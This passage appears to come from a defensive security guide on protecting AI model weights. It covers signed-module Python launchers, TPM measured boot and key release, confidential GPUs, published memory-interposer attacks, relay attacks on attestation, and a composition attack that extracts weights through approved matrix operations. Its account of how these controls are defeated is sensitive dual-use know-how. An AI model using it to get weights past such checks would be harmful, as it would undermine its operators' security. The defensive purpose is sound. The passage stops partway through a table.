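Suppose the 400 inference servers run a Python program with 14,000 Python files installed. The aim is an image in which Python loads only modules the organisation has signed. Engineers first run the existing server with an audit hook that only logs, long enough to cover a start, a crash and every type of request. If the log lists 3,000 files, they can leave out most of the other 11,000, which leaves less code to vet.

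The build service then puts the Python files, compiled libraries and interpreter into one dm-verity image. The IPE policy from the previous section already allows programs from that image by its root hash. The build must also mark each module as executable, because the kernel's check considers file permissions and Python modules normally aren't executable.

A small compiled launcher replaces the `python` command. In outline, it works like this:

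```
BEFORE PYTHON STARTS
    add the open hook and the audit hook in C
    ignore environment variables, user folders and start-up files

OPEN HOOK, for every file that Python is about to execute
    open the file and run the kernel's execution check on it
    if the check fails: log the file name and end the process
    otherwise: read the file into memory and give Python that copy

AUDIT HOOK
    always:        block any pickle function that is not on a short list
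    after warm-up: if the server compiles text, imports a new module,
                   loads a library or starts another program,
                   log the event and end the process

START the module serving.inference, or its worker module, and nothing else
```

The launcher always enforces the check, whatever the process settings. The Linux kernel documentation recommends offering this behavior as an option in custom builds. Speed shouldn't be a concern, because even if each check took a millisecond, 3,000 files would add three seconds to a start that already takes 15 minutes.

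The line about start-up files addresses a method that attackers used against LiteLLM, the Python package discussed earlier. The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) reports that the October release included a file ending in `.pth`. Python reads such files when it starts, and this one launched the malware before any program imported LiteLLM. An engineer who reviewed only the server's own imports would have missed it.

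Python 3.15, released in October 2026, begins to phase out code in `.pth` files and adds a separate, more visible type of start-up file (Python, 2026). Python's Steering Council noted when it accepted the proposal, *PEP 829*, that the change narrows one route for supply-chain attacks but leaves the broader threat largely unchanged. The launcher should skip both types of file.

A workload that can read model weights should also use a Python build without remote debugging. Since Python 3.14, an outside program can make a running process execute a script. Python's *Remote debugging attachment protocol* explains that this takes elevated privileges on most systems, but an intruder with root access may have them.

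Most of the work lies in fixing what the new rules break:

| What breaks | Why | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Bytecode caches | Python saves a compiled copy of each module beside the source, and can't write to a read-only image | Create the copies during the build, so that the image's root hash covers them |
| Compiled extensions | Some packages compile or unpack a library into a temporary folder on first use, and IPE then refuses to load it | Compile them during the build and store them in the image |
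| Worker processes | Python often starts one process per GPU with an inline command, and sends it data as pickles | Give the launcher a second fixed entry point, and list the pickle functions that workers need |
| Chat templates | The usual template library turns each template into Python code on first use | Process every template during warm-up |
| Late imports | A module loads only when a rare type of request arrives | Import it during warm-up |
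| Library searches | Python runs a shell or a system tool to find a library | Give the library's full path |
| Run-time code generation | PyTorch's compiler writes new code to suit the model | Turn it off or generate the code in advance; GPU code needs separate treatment |

An organisation can't switch on every restriction, because a rule against all inline commands and pickles would block the worker processes that a server with eight GPUs needs to start. Engineers should keep the audit hook in log-only mode until about a week passes without an unexplained event, because a single missed import would end the process and interrupt customers' requests.

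Engineers can test the result with a harmless script that prints one word. They try to run it from a temporary folder, as an inline command, through standard input, as an extra module, from a `.pth` file and from a pickle. Each attempt should fail and produce a log entry on another machine. If any attempt succeeds, the most likely cause is a second copy of Python that came with an administration tool.

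An intruder who exploits a flaw in the running server is harder to stop. The hooks share the server's memory, so an intruder who can change that memory can disable them. The open hook doesn't stop an intruder who reuses functions the server has already loaded, and the audit hook may record nothing. A limit on outgoing traffic, enforced by a different machine, doesn't depend on Python and can still slow the theft.

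## Releasing the decryption key only to machines that prove what they booted

The kernel policy and the Python launcher protect the weights only while a server runs the operating system that the organisation built for it. An intruder who reboots a server with his own kernel removes both checks and can make the server report that they are still on. The key server therefore sends the decryption key only after a chip in the requesting machine has signed a report of what it booted.

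*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the same arrangement for a manufacturer that releases a machine-learning model, or the key to one, only to devices that pass such a check. The document, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) as RFC 9334, also defines the roles in the exchange.

### How a TPM register records the boot

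The chip is usually a TPM, which has a set of registers that software can't overwrite. Software can only extend a register by sending the TPM a measurement. The TPM then hashes the register's old value together with the measurement and stores the result:

```
new value = SHA-256(old value, measurement)
```

At power-on, a small piece of protected start-up code hashes the firmware and extends a register with the hash before the firmware runs. The firmware does the same with the boot loader, and the boot loader with the kernel, so a malicious kernel's hash is recorded in the register before that kernel can do anything.

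Suppose that one register covers the boot loader and the kernel. With invented and shortened values, two extensions look like this:

| Step | Approved kernel | Intruder's kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Register at power-on | 0000…0000 | 0000…0000 |
| The firmware measures the boot loader, 91fe…20c4 | SHA-256(0000…0000, 91fe…20c4) = 3c07…d19a | The same |
| The boot loader measures the kernel | SHA-256(3c07…d19a, e6a2…7f35) = 58bd…0e61 | SHA-256(3c07…d19a, 0bd4…99c2) = f172…4a8e |

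The intruder needs the register to hold 58bd…0e61. If he extends it again with the approved kernel's hash, he gets the hash of f172…4a8e and e6a2…7f35, which is a third, unrelated value. He would need a measurement that gives 58bd…0e61 when hashed with f172…4a8e, and the only known way to find one is guessing, which would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Restarting the server resets the register to zero, but the boot loader then measures his kernel again.

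Real machines use several registers and many more measurements. A log in *PCR Boot Events*, part of the documentation for the open-source networking project strongSwan, lists 136 measurements from one boot of an Ubuntu machine.

The record is reliable only if every stage that writes to it is. A boot loader can't change the hash that the firmware recorded for it, but it can record a false hash for the kernel. An intruder who exploits a flaw in an approved boot loader could start his own kernel and record the approved kernel's hash. The organisation therefore has to stop accepting a boot loader as soon as it learns of such a flaw.

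Secure Boot refuses unapproved boot programs, whereas measured boot lets every program run and records it. Measured boot therefore has no effect until another machine acts on the record, but an intruder on the booted machine can't switch off a decision made elsewhere. For instance, the key server would withhold the key from a machine that booted a vulnerable shim, even one that still passes Secure Boot, because its policy would not accept the shim's hash. A weight server should use both methods.

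### From a random number to a released key

In the example cluster, the roles in RFC 9334 fall to these parties:

| Role | Who fills it | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The inference server, including its TPM | Evidence of what it started |
| Verifier | A separate service run by the security team | A judgement of that evidence |
| Relying party | The key server | The decision to release the key |
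| Endorser | The TPM's manufacturer | A certificate that the chip is genuine |
| Reference value provider | The build service and the server's manufacturer | The expected hashes |

When an inference server restarts, the exchange takes eight steps:

1. The server creates a temporary key pair and asks the verifier for a challenge. The verifier replies with a fresh random number, called a nonce.
2. The server's TPM signs a quote, a statement that covers the register values, the nonce and a hash of the temporary public key.
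3. The server sends the quote to the verifier, along with the event log, which lists every measurement in order.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the TPM key that the organisation registered for this server. It also checks the nonce, so an intruder can't replay an old quote.
5. The verifier repeats all the extensions in the event log. If it arrives at the register values in the quote, nobody has altered the log, and the verifier compares the entries with its reference values.
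6. If everything matches, the verifier signs a token that names the server and its temporary public key. The token expires after five minutes.
7. The server presents the token to the key server, together with the job's `inference-prod` certificate.
8. The key server checks both, encrypts the weight key so that only the holder of the temporary private key can read it, sends it and logs the release.

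NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* follows nearly the same order for confidential virtual machines, which keep their memory encrypted. In that flow, the verifier also rejects a machine if its security features are disabled or its GPU is in an unapproved state. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* adds that the system must fail closed when evidence or policy doesn't match, and must log key releases without recording the keys or weights.

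RFC 9334 calls the eight-step exchange the passport model, because the server itself carries the verifier's result to the key server. In the background-check model, the server gives its evidence to the key server, which forwards it to the verifier. In the passport model, the result can be out of date if the verifier has changed its policy since issuing it, but this matters little with a five-minute token. The key server also needs no connection to the verifier in this model. In both models the server can't get a key while the verifier is down, so the organisation should run more than one copy of the verifier.

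The nonce shows that the TPM signed the quote recently, but the measurements in the quote may be weeks old because the machine made them when it last booted.

Some designs use a TPM to seal the key instead of relying on a verifier. The TPM encrypts the key and decrypts it only when chosen registers hold chosen values. Sealing works during a network outage, but nobody can revoke the machine's permission remotely or see when the machine used it, so release by a key server is the better choice for weights.

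Hashing a terabyte of weights would delay every start, so the weight file doesn't belong in the boot measurements. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a public draft from the research organisation MITRE and two companies, recommends authenticated encryption instead. Decryption then fails if anyone has changed the file, so the server checks the weights while it loads them.

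### Recording the files that run after boot

The boot measurements end with the kernel and anything the boot loader loads with it. IMA, which can also refuse unsigned files, can continue the record from there. When a program starts or loads a library, IMA hashes the file, adds the hash and the file's path to a measurement log, and extends register 10 of the TPM. It does this before the file runs, so an intruder's program can't prevent its own entry. If the intruder deletes the entry later, replaying the log no longer produces the value in the register.

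Programs start in a slightly different order each time, so register 10 has no single expected value, and a verifier has to check each file in the log. Keylime, an open-source attestation tool, does this with an agent on each server and a verifier elsewhere. According to Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring*, the verifier repeatedly requests quotes of register 10 and compares the logged files with a list of approved hashes. The document suggests testing this by running a harmless script that isn't on the list. In the sample output, the verifier finds 781 good entries and one unknown file, marks the server as failed and stops polling it.

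The script in that test still runs, because IMA's log only detects it and doesn't block it. However, Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime for runtime monitoring* describes sending a server an encrypted file that the Keylime agent decrypts only if the machine meets the TPM policy and matches the list of approved files. An organisation could deliver the key to the weights this way.

Keylime's demonstration policy would be a poor choice for a weight server. It leaves out files in tmpfs and in the layered file system that most containers use, which on the example cluster could include the inference server itself. The policy also covers programs, libraries and kernel modules but not text that Python reads, so a notebook cell leaves no entry.

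The immutable image that suits the inference servers makes this easier. Its root hash is in the signed boot image, so a single boot measurement covers every file in the operating system. Linux can also add an entry to IMA's log when it sets up another dm-verity disk, so one more hash can cover the inference server's own image. The verifier then checks a few images instead of thousands of files. Red Hat warns that measuring large numbers of files can slow a system significantly, which is another reason to measure whole images.

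### Twenty-four valid combinations

Suppose the 500 servers run four firmware versions, three kernels and two GPU driver versions. If the verifier compared one final value that depended on all three, it would need 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 expected values. A fourth kernel would add eight more. The real number would be higher, because boot measurements can include details that vary between healthy machines, such as the firmware's disk boot order.

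With a policy based on the event log, the verifier checks each component separately instead of every combination, so it needs 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 hashes, and a fourth kernel adds one more. It can also ignore entries that don't affect security.

A policy based on signers needs even less upkeep. When Secure Boot is on, the firmware records which certificate it used to accept a boot program. The verifier can require the organisation's own certificate and accept any kernel signed under it, so a new kernel needs no new entry. But this policy, like any based on signers, also accepts old versions. Nine hashes are few enough to list exactly, so the weight servers should use the list.

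Firmware hashes have to come from the servers' manufacturers. IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* lists CoRIM, a shared format for such values, which was still a draft in March 2026. The build service can calculate kernel and driver hashes from the image itself. Copying hashes from a running server is quicker but risky, because if an intruder has already altered that server, the hashes of the altered files would go on the approved list.

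Most refusals will have an innocent cause. Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime for measured boot attestation* states that any change to the system, including a kernel update, alters the boot process and makes attestation fail. If the example cluster's engineers install a new kernel before the verifier has its hash, every server they restart will be refused the key. Restarting 20 servers every 20 minutes would leave 120 servers, or 24 percent of the cluster, idle after two hours.

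The order of an update prevents this:

1. The build service calculates the new hash, and two people approve adding it to the reference values.
2. Engineers update one server of each type and confirm that it receives the weight key.
3. The update tool restarts the rest in groups, and moves on only when every server in a group has loaded the weights.
4. The security team removes the old kernel's hash once no server needs it, including for an emergency rollback.

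Step 4 is easy to forget because nothing breaks without it. If staff skip it, an intruder could restart a server with an old approved kernel and exploit a flaw that the update fixed. Hardware repairs can also cause false refusals, because a replacement mainboard may arrive with a fifth firmware version. Staff should update the board's firmware to an approved version before the server returns to the weight zone, rather than add the fifth version to the list just to get the server working.

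### Ways past a valid proof

Birkholz and colleagues point out that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces evidence. Spina and colleagues address this by repeating the check throughout a job's life, every 60 seconds by default. They also treat a machine as failed if it stays silent for two intervals, and any failure ends its access to keys. On the example cluster, an intruder with a 10-gigabit link could copy 150 gigabytes in those two minutes, or 15 percent of the weight file. According to the draft, repeated checks that compare the kernel's main tables with known good values also miss hooks that an attacker attaches to individual kernel functions.

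**Keys that stay in memory.** A server that loses access to the key server still has the decrypted weights, and probably the key. When a server fails a check, another machine, such as the network switch, therefore has to cut its network connection. SUSE notes that Keylime can run scripts when a machine fails its measurements, which could trigger the cutoff. A false alarm on one inference server reduces the service's capacity by a quarter of a percent, so the team can make the cutoff automatic.

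An intruder may also have copied the key, which would decrypt any copy of the file in storage or backup that was encrypted with it. Re-encrypting the stored copies with a new key protects them, but not a copy the intruder has already taken. The loader should erase the key from memory once it has decrypted the weights. The organisation can also encrypt each server's local copy with a different key, so that a stolen key decrypts only one server's copy.

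**Proofs from another machine.** An intruder who requests the key from his own laptop can't produce a quote that passes verification. He could instead pass the verifier's nonce to a healthy inference server, have its TPM sign a quote, and present it as his own. Spina and colleagues call this a relay attack and require the evidence to include a commitment to the public key that protects the connection. In the example, the TPM signs the hash of the temporary public key, and the key server encrypts the weight key with that public key. The laptop can relay the quote and the token but can't decrypt the reply. This protection fails if an intruder controls the healthy server and copies its temporary private key.

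A thief could also buy a server of the same model and boot a stolen copy of the approved image on it. The server's TPM would be genuine and its measurements correct, and the thief would have as much time as he wanted for physical attacks. Birkholz and colleagues make the general point that a manufacturer's endorsement shows that a device is authentic, but not that it should have access. The verifier therefore needs a list of the TPM keys in the cluster's own 500 servers.

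In many servers the TPM is a separate chip, and measurements travel to it over a simple connection on the mainboard. In 2018 Jeremy Boone of the security firm NCC Group demonstrated TPM Genie, a small device that sits on this connection and alters the messages. With the device in place, a machine could start an unapproved kernel while the TPM received the approved kernel's hash. The attacker needs to open the server, so locked racks and tamper alarms are the main defence. Since version 6.10, released in 2024, Linux can encrypt and authenticate much of its own traffic with the TPM, but the firmware has usually sent its measurements before the kernel starts. A TPM built into the processor has no exposed connection, but researchers have extracted secrets from some of those too.

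Rented virtual machines usually have a virtual TPM, which is software on the provider's host. Red Hat's *Ensuring system integrity with Keylime* warns that a virtual TPM's measurements depend on the integrity of that host. An intruder who controls the host could make the virtual TPM report any values they choose.

Whoever controls the verifier can issue a token for any machine, and whoever can edit the reference values can get the same result with less effort. Changes to those values therefore need the same two-person review as code. Spina and colleagues separate the values by owner, so that a customer's administrator can approve new applications but not a different kernel. The example cluster could apply the same rule to its research team.

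Birkholz and colleagues suggest that the relying party make the verifier prove its own state before accepting its results. This catches altered software on the verifier, but not a bad reference value entered by an authorised person. Having different teams run two verifiers, with the key server requiring a token from each, is stronger. The verifiers are separate defences only if the teams also approve reference values separately.

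### Publishing measurements so that outsiders can check them

An insider who secretly adds one hash to the reference values is hard to catch if only insiders can read the list. Apple instead uses a public transparency log for Private Cloud Compute, the service it announced in June 2024 to run larger AI models for its customers' devices. The log records the measurements of every production release, and a customer's device encrypts its request only to servers whose attested measurements appear there. Apple also promised to publish the software images within 90 days of logging them, and gave researchers a tool for running them on a Mac.

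Here the relying party is the customer's device, and the design protects customers' data from Apple itself. An Apple employee who wanted to run altered software would have to log its measurements, and researchers could later ask what the software was. The log can't prove that the software is free of flaws, and an entry reveals little until somebody examines the corresponding image.

Smaller companies use Sigstore's public log in a similar way. Tinfoil's *attestation architecture* describes protected virtual machines that run a fixed firmware version. Anyone can compare that version's build record with the firmware in use. *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, a slide deck by Trzupek from the certificate company DigiCert, shows a deployment that logs the quote itself before the key server releases the model key. Both sources are vendors' accounts of their own products.

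A laboratory protecting its own weights has less reason to publish, because outsiders couldn't rebuild an inference server whose source code they haven't seen. It can use a private log with outside witnesses, as it does for its signatures. The key server would then refuse any machine whose measurements aren't in the log, and a monitor would compare every new entry with the build service's records. An insider who adds his own kernel to the reference values would also have to log it, and the monitor would find no matching build.

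## Protected processors and the code that runs on accelerators

After the key server releases the weight key, the decrypted weights sit in the memory of the machine that received it, where anyone with root can read them. A trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor mode that RAND requires at SL4, can hide them from the host's administrator and operating system. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked this kind of protection fourth in importance among AI security measures.

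### Confidential virtual machines

On an ordinary cloud server, a program called the hypervisor runs several virtual machines and can read the memory of all of them. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX create confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that software can't read. An administrator who copies this memory gets only ciphertext. The processor also blocks the hypervisor from changing the memory.

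The organisation still has to trust the chipmaker. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, this means trusting that AMD has built no backdoor into the chip, keeps its root keys safe, and has left no exploitable flaw in the firmware of the chip's security processor.

A confidential virtual machine proves its state much as a TPM does, except that the processor signs the report. The verifier must confirm that the signature traces back to the processor's manufacturer (Bicakci, 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*), but otherwise makes the same checks as for a TPM. The key server then sends the weight key into the virtual machine's encrypted memory.

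Running the inference server inside a protected virtual machine shields the weights from the host, but not from an intruder who takes over the server. The kernel policy, the Python launcher and the ban on interactive sessions therefore have to apply inside the virtual machine too.

### Adding the GPU

The GPU does its arithmetic on readable weights, so it needs protection as well. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2025), an industry group, tells developers to pass data only to accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) that have proved their state and have a TEE of their own. NVIDIA offers a confidential mode on its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. On the example cluster, it would work in five steps:

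1. Each GPU signs a report of its identity, firmware and security settings.
2. The processor signs a report on the virtual machine that includes a reference to the GPU reports.
3. The verifier judges all the reports together.
4. The key server sends the weight key to the virtual machine.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted connection.

According to Fortanix, which sells confidential computing products, the link in step 2 stops attacks that checking the processor alone would miss. Deshpande (2026) notes in *Challenges of Remote Attestation for Confidential Computing (CC) Workloads* that every component has its own attestation, but the decision has to cover the whole machine. With eight GPUs in each server, the verifier would have to appraise nine reports per server, or 4,500 across the cluster.

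According to Thiergart and colleagues, Blackwell relies on a TEE on the CPU to isolate its memory and verify code. An intruder who breaks the CPU's protection can therefore get at the weights without attacking the GPU.

Encrypting transfers to the GPU slows a job more when the job moves a lot of data, so the organisation should time its own models with the mode on and off.

### Cheap attacks on the memory connection

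Four attacks published in 2025 and 2026 used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. Among them, WireTap and Battering RAM worked on DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail extended the approach to DDR5, which newer servers use.

| Attack | Access needed | Reported cost | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | An interposer in the server | Up to $1,000 | Attestation keys of SGX, Intel's technology for protecting single programs |
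| Battering RAM, 2025 | Limited access to the mainboard | Under €50 | Reading and writing of memory that SGX protects; AMD's SEV was also vulnerable |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | An interposer, and control of the operating system kernel | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |
| DDRop, 2026 | Control of the server's software, and brief physical access | Under $200 | Full control of TDX virtual machines and forged reports; less on SEV-SNP |

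The costs for WireTap and Battering RAM come from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) and KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks to the same weakness. The processor encrypts identical data at the same address to identical ciphertext, so an attacker who watches the memory connection can tell when a value repeats and gradually work out secrets. Intel's earlier SGX design for personal computers did not have this weakness. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the move to a design with this weakness came with an increase in protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. The DDRop attack exploits a related gap by silently discarding writes to memory. The processor accepts the old data because it cannot check whether the data is current.

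TEE.fail matters most for key release. Chuang and colleagues built their interposer with tweezers, simple soldering irons and second-hand equipment, although earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that passed as fully up to date, which let them sign attestation reports for unprotected machines. They also presented the attestation of an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own, and ran GPU jobs outside any TEE. A key server that trusted any genuine Intel key would have sent the weight key to an unprotected machine.

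The vendors do not plan to fix this. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that Intel still considers such physical attacks out of scope. SecurityWeek reports that AMD took the same position on Battering RAM, and that Intel urged customers to protect their machines physically. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial threat models for accelerators, including NVIDIA's, also exclude physical attacks. Intel and AMD repeated the argument for DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, and no simple software patch is possible because the flaw is in the hardware. AMD has added a start-up check for one kind of memory tampering, but *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that a cheap interposer has already evaded it.

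### Owner-run and rented data centres

The vendors' position is reasonable for a laboratory that runs its own building. Someone has to open one of the 500 servers to install an interposer, and locked racks, cameras and a rule that technicians work in pairs make that hard to do unseen. Staff should also inspect the memory slots when a server arrives or returns from repair, because an attacker could install one before delivery.

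Guards don't help against attacks that need only software, and researchers published several on AMD processors in 2026:

- *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor can misdirect the chip's internal traffic during start-up, which leaves critical memory protections unset. The hypervisor can then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory, or forge its reports.
- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes the extraction of the root secret behind the attestation keys on AMD's EPYC Milan processors.
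- *SKYFALL* describes a way for privileged software to recover data from confidential virtual machines out of the processor's cache.

These attacks suit an intruder who has taken over a host remotely, the case confidential computing should handle best. The verifier should therefore require the firmware version that fixes each flaw, where one exists. It can't rely on this for Milan, because someone who has extracted the root secret may be able to forge a report with any version number. The organisation should keep the weights off Milan processors or assume that their hosts can read them.

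In a rented data centre, the provider's staff can open the servers and its administrators control the hypervisor. A confidential virtual machine still protects the weights from an administrator who has only remote access and no working exploit, but not from one who can also reach the hardware. The laboratory therefore has to trust the provider's physical security, which it can't check through an attestation report.

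The attestation report also doesn't prove where the machine is. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert a connection meant for a genuine protected server to a compromised machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The researchers tested seven ways of tying the proof to the connection, and none prevented this.

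Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only specific processors known to be in secure locations. The example cluster already needs such a list for its TPMs and can add the identities of its processors and GPUs. A key extracted from a server the thief bought himself is then useless, so he has to reach one of the 500 listed machines. A laboratory that rents its servers can keep the same list, but it has to rely on the provider to tell it which machines are in the building. The list is also harder to maintain because providers move customers between machines.

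### GPU programs that the host never checks

The host's allowlist covers programs that run on the CPU. GPU programs (also called kernels, but unrelated to the operating system's kernel) reach the GPU as data. The inference server passes them to the driver, which loads them. Many don't exist as files beforehand, because PyTorch's compiler can write a new GPU program while the server runs, and the driver can translate portable code into instructions for the particular GPU. IPE and IMA, the operating system kernel's mechanisms for checking files, can confirm that the server and driver are approved, but they don't check GPU programs generated this way.

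On an ordinary server this gap adds little risk, because an intruder who can send programs to the GPU can usually also have the driver copy the weights to the host. The gap matters once the GPU hides its memory from the host, because a GPU program is then one of the few things that can still read the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues set two rules for accelerators in the weight zone. SI-7(15) requires the accelerator to check a signature on all code before running it, including the operator binaries (the small programs for steps such as matrix multiplication). IA-3 requires each accelerator to prove its identity with a key anchored in its hardware and to sign measurements of its firmware. Accelerators that share a job must also authenticate each other before they exchange data, without relying on the host.

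To follow SI-7(15), the example cluster's build service would have to generate the GPU programs for each model in advance, sign them and turn off compilation at run time. An automatic service that signed whatever the compiler produced on the server would also sign an intruder's code. Current Blackwell GPUs rely on the CPU's TEE to verify code, so a compromised CPU would defeat the signature check as well.

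### When approved operations add up to a leak

Signing each operation doesn't settle whether a combination of them is safe. Suppose that a layer of the model multiplies its input by this small weight matrix:

```
W = | 3  1 |
    | 2  5 |

ordinary input (1, 2):       W × (1, 2) = (5, 12)
identity matrix as input:    W × | 1  0 |  =  | 3  1 |
                                 | 0  1 |     | 2  5 |
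```

Multiplying the weights by the ordinary input gives two numbers that mix them together, while multiplying by the identity matrix gives the weights themselves. Every model needs to multiply matrices and copy results back to the host, so the organisation will have signed both operations. An intruder who controls the host could run them one after the other on each part of the model. If the example cluster's 1-terabyte file consisted of matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each, about 30,000 repetitions would extract all of it.

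Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it. Their draft names two possible remedies.

**Verifying the sequence of tasks.** Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *Ascend-CC*, built this on an AI accelerator from Huawei, the employer of several of the researchers. Their design trusts only the accelerator and treats the entire host as hostile. The keys stay in a security module on the chip. Simplified to the case where one laboratory owns both the model and the prompts, it works like this:

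1. The laboratory encrypts the weights and the operator binaries, and computes an authentication code (a hash that requires a secret key) over the binaries in their approved order.
2. The host loads the encrypted files onto the accelerator and creates a list of tasks, each pointing to the memory address of one binary.
3. The host reports these addresses to the laboratory, which returns authentication codes for the addresses and for the approved order.
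4. When the host gives the order to run, the accelerator cuts off the host's access to the model, the data and the task list.
5. The accelerator recomputes the codes from the tasks and binaries it actually holds, and stops if anything differs.
6. It decrypts the weights, runs the model, encrypts the answer and lets the host read only that.

An intruder who inserts a multiplication, reorders the tasks or points a task at a different binary causes a mismatch at step 5. Separately, the accelerator's memory manager stops the host from giving the weights' address as the location to read the output from.

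Dhar and colleagues measured the overhead on language models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters:

| Test | Added time |
|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (125 million parameters), 50-token input | 16.03% |
| The same model, about 2,000 tokens | 0.91% |
| Llama models (7 to 13 billion parameters) | Generally under 0.1% |
| Loading GPT-Neo | 50–71% |

The overhead shrinks for larger models because the extra work stays nearly constant while the arithmetic grows. Loading adds a delay only once. The accelerator decrypted at most 6.1 gigabytes per second. If eight such chips shared the example cluster's weight file, each would need about 20 seconds for its 125 gigabytes at that rate, and perhaps 80 seconds at the slower 1.6 gigabytes per second measured for larger blocks of data. Both times are short compared with the 15 minutes allowed for loading.

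These results cover inference only, with one request at a time. Dhar and colleagues describe their security analysis as informal and leave out side channels (leaks through timing, power use and similar signals). They argue that physical access wouldn't help an attacker because everything entering and leaving the chip is encrypted, but they did not test attacks on the chip itself, where the weights are readable. The draft's control SR-9 calls for tamper protection on the chip.

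The organisation could allow only fused kernels, which are GPU programs that each combine many operations. One kernel could run a whole pass through the model, taking weights and a prompt and outputting only the next token, so the host would have no separate multiplication to misuse. Reviewers would have to confirm that no kernel leaks weights, either alone or when the host calls several in an unexpected order, which is realistic for five kernels but not for thousands.

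| | Verified task sequences | Fused kernels |
|---|---|---|
| What the organisation approves | A list of operations in a fixed order | A few large programs |
| What it needs from the chipmaker | New firmware | Nothing new, according to the draft |
| Main cost | Years of work with the chipmaker | More complicated engineering by the organisation |
| Measured overhead | Under 0.1% for most large models tested | No figure in the draft |

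Fused kernels are the more practical choice for the 400 inference servers, because an organisation can start work on them without waiting for a chipmaker. But every other GPU program still has to be blocked. On Blackwell, software inside the confidential virtual machine does this, so the attacks on CPUs described above apply here too.

Thiergart and colleagues list two open questions: whether either remedy is feasible for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability, and whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. Inference is the easiest of the four because it repeats nearly the same operations for every token. Training is also repetitive, but it has to save checkpoints, so an approved sequence of operations must let the weights leave the accelerator in encrypted form.

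Interpretability research fits this approach worst. Researchers often run operations one at a time and choose the next after seeing the result, so nobody can approve the full sequence beforehand. They also need the model's intermediate values, but the Ascend-CC design releases only its final output. On the example cluster's 40 interpretability servers, the organisation can sign the common operations. It should still assume that a researcher who is allowed to combine them freely can extract the weights, and it should therefore limit how much data leaves those servers.

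## Letting researchers change code quickly near the weights

The controls so far assume that somebody reviews code before it runs near the weights. An engineer who releases a new inference server every two weeks can wait an hour for a colleague to read the change. A researcher may change one line, look at the result and decide what to change next many times a day, and waiting an hour each time would make it impossible to work this way.

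Google concedes that, in its own system, iterative development of machine-learning code and high-frequency data analysis "do not lend themselves well to human code reviews before deployment". It says it has "alternative controls that compensate for human review" but doesn't say what they are. The nearest hint is that an approved exception may still require Google to be able to trace a program back to its saved source code.

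*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper by Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), gives more detail on why the fit is bad. It explains that training often consists of ad hoc steps that nobody records in one place, and that many training libraries let people load new code or data into a running job. An admission check would miss that code. The paper's remedies include an execution sandbox, in which each job declares its inputs and outputs in advance. The sandbox blocks everything else and records each access.

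Chaudhuri and colleagues propose the sandbox as a way to record what went into a model, not as Google's substitute for review. It would still be a good substitute for weights, since a copying script could send data only to destinations on its list. They also warn that the organisation would have to require every workflow to run in the sandbox, and that the specialised hardware used for training is hard to sandbox.

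### What approval costs a team that makes 40 runs a day

Suppose that eight researchers on the example cluster each make five runs in an eight-hour day. Each run then takes 96 minutes, including the time to edit the code, run it and read the result. If every run depends on the one before, waiting for approval lengthens each cycle:

| Approval time per run | Total waiting for 40 runs | Runs the team can make in a day |
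|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 7 minutes | 40 |
| 5 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes | 38 |
| 30 minutes | 20 hours | 30 |
| 2 hours | 80 hours | 18 |
| 4 hours | 160 hours | 11 |
| 24 hours | 960 hours | 8 at most |

The table overstates the loss for work that researchers can plan. Someone comparing five learning rates can submit all five runs together and wait once. The table is about right for debugging, where researchers don't know what to change next until the first change has failed.

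Review also takes up employees' time. Spending ten minutes on each of the 40 changes would take one reviewer 6 hours and 40 minutes, or most of a workday. Requiring two reviewers per change would double the total.

The last row matters because RAND's SL4 includes a 24-hour wait before accepting changes to the code that handles weight access. If the organisation counted all research code in that category, the team would drop from 40 runs a day to eight. It is better to confine decryption to a small loader, as in Anthropic's design, and apply the 24-hour wait only to that loader.

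### Two research jobs under five arrangements

The cost of a control depends on the work, so it helps to follow two particular jobs.

In the first, a researcher fine-tuning the model wants to change the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. She wants mistakes in the final answer to count more than mistakes in the steps leading to it, and she expects to adjust the code ten times before it works.

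In the second, an interpretability researcher studies activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it processes a prompt. He has 2,000 prompts, half true statements and half false, and wants to find where in the model the activations for the two groups differ. He uses each result to choose which layer to examine next.

| Arrangement | Delay per run | What the researcher loses | What an attacker gains from a researcher's account |
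|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on interactive coding in the weight zone | As long as testing and review take | The freedom to try the next idea at once | A chance to get bad code past the reviewers |
| Automated signing, with review afterwards | About 5 minutes | Very little | At least one unreviewed run beside the weights |
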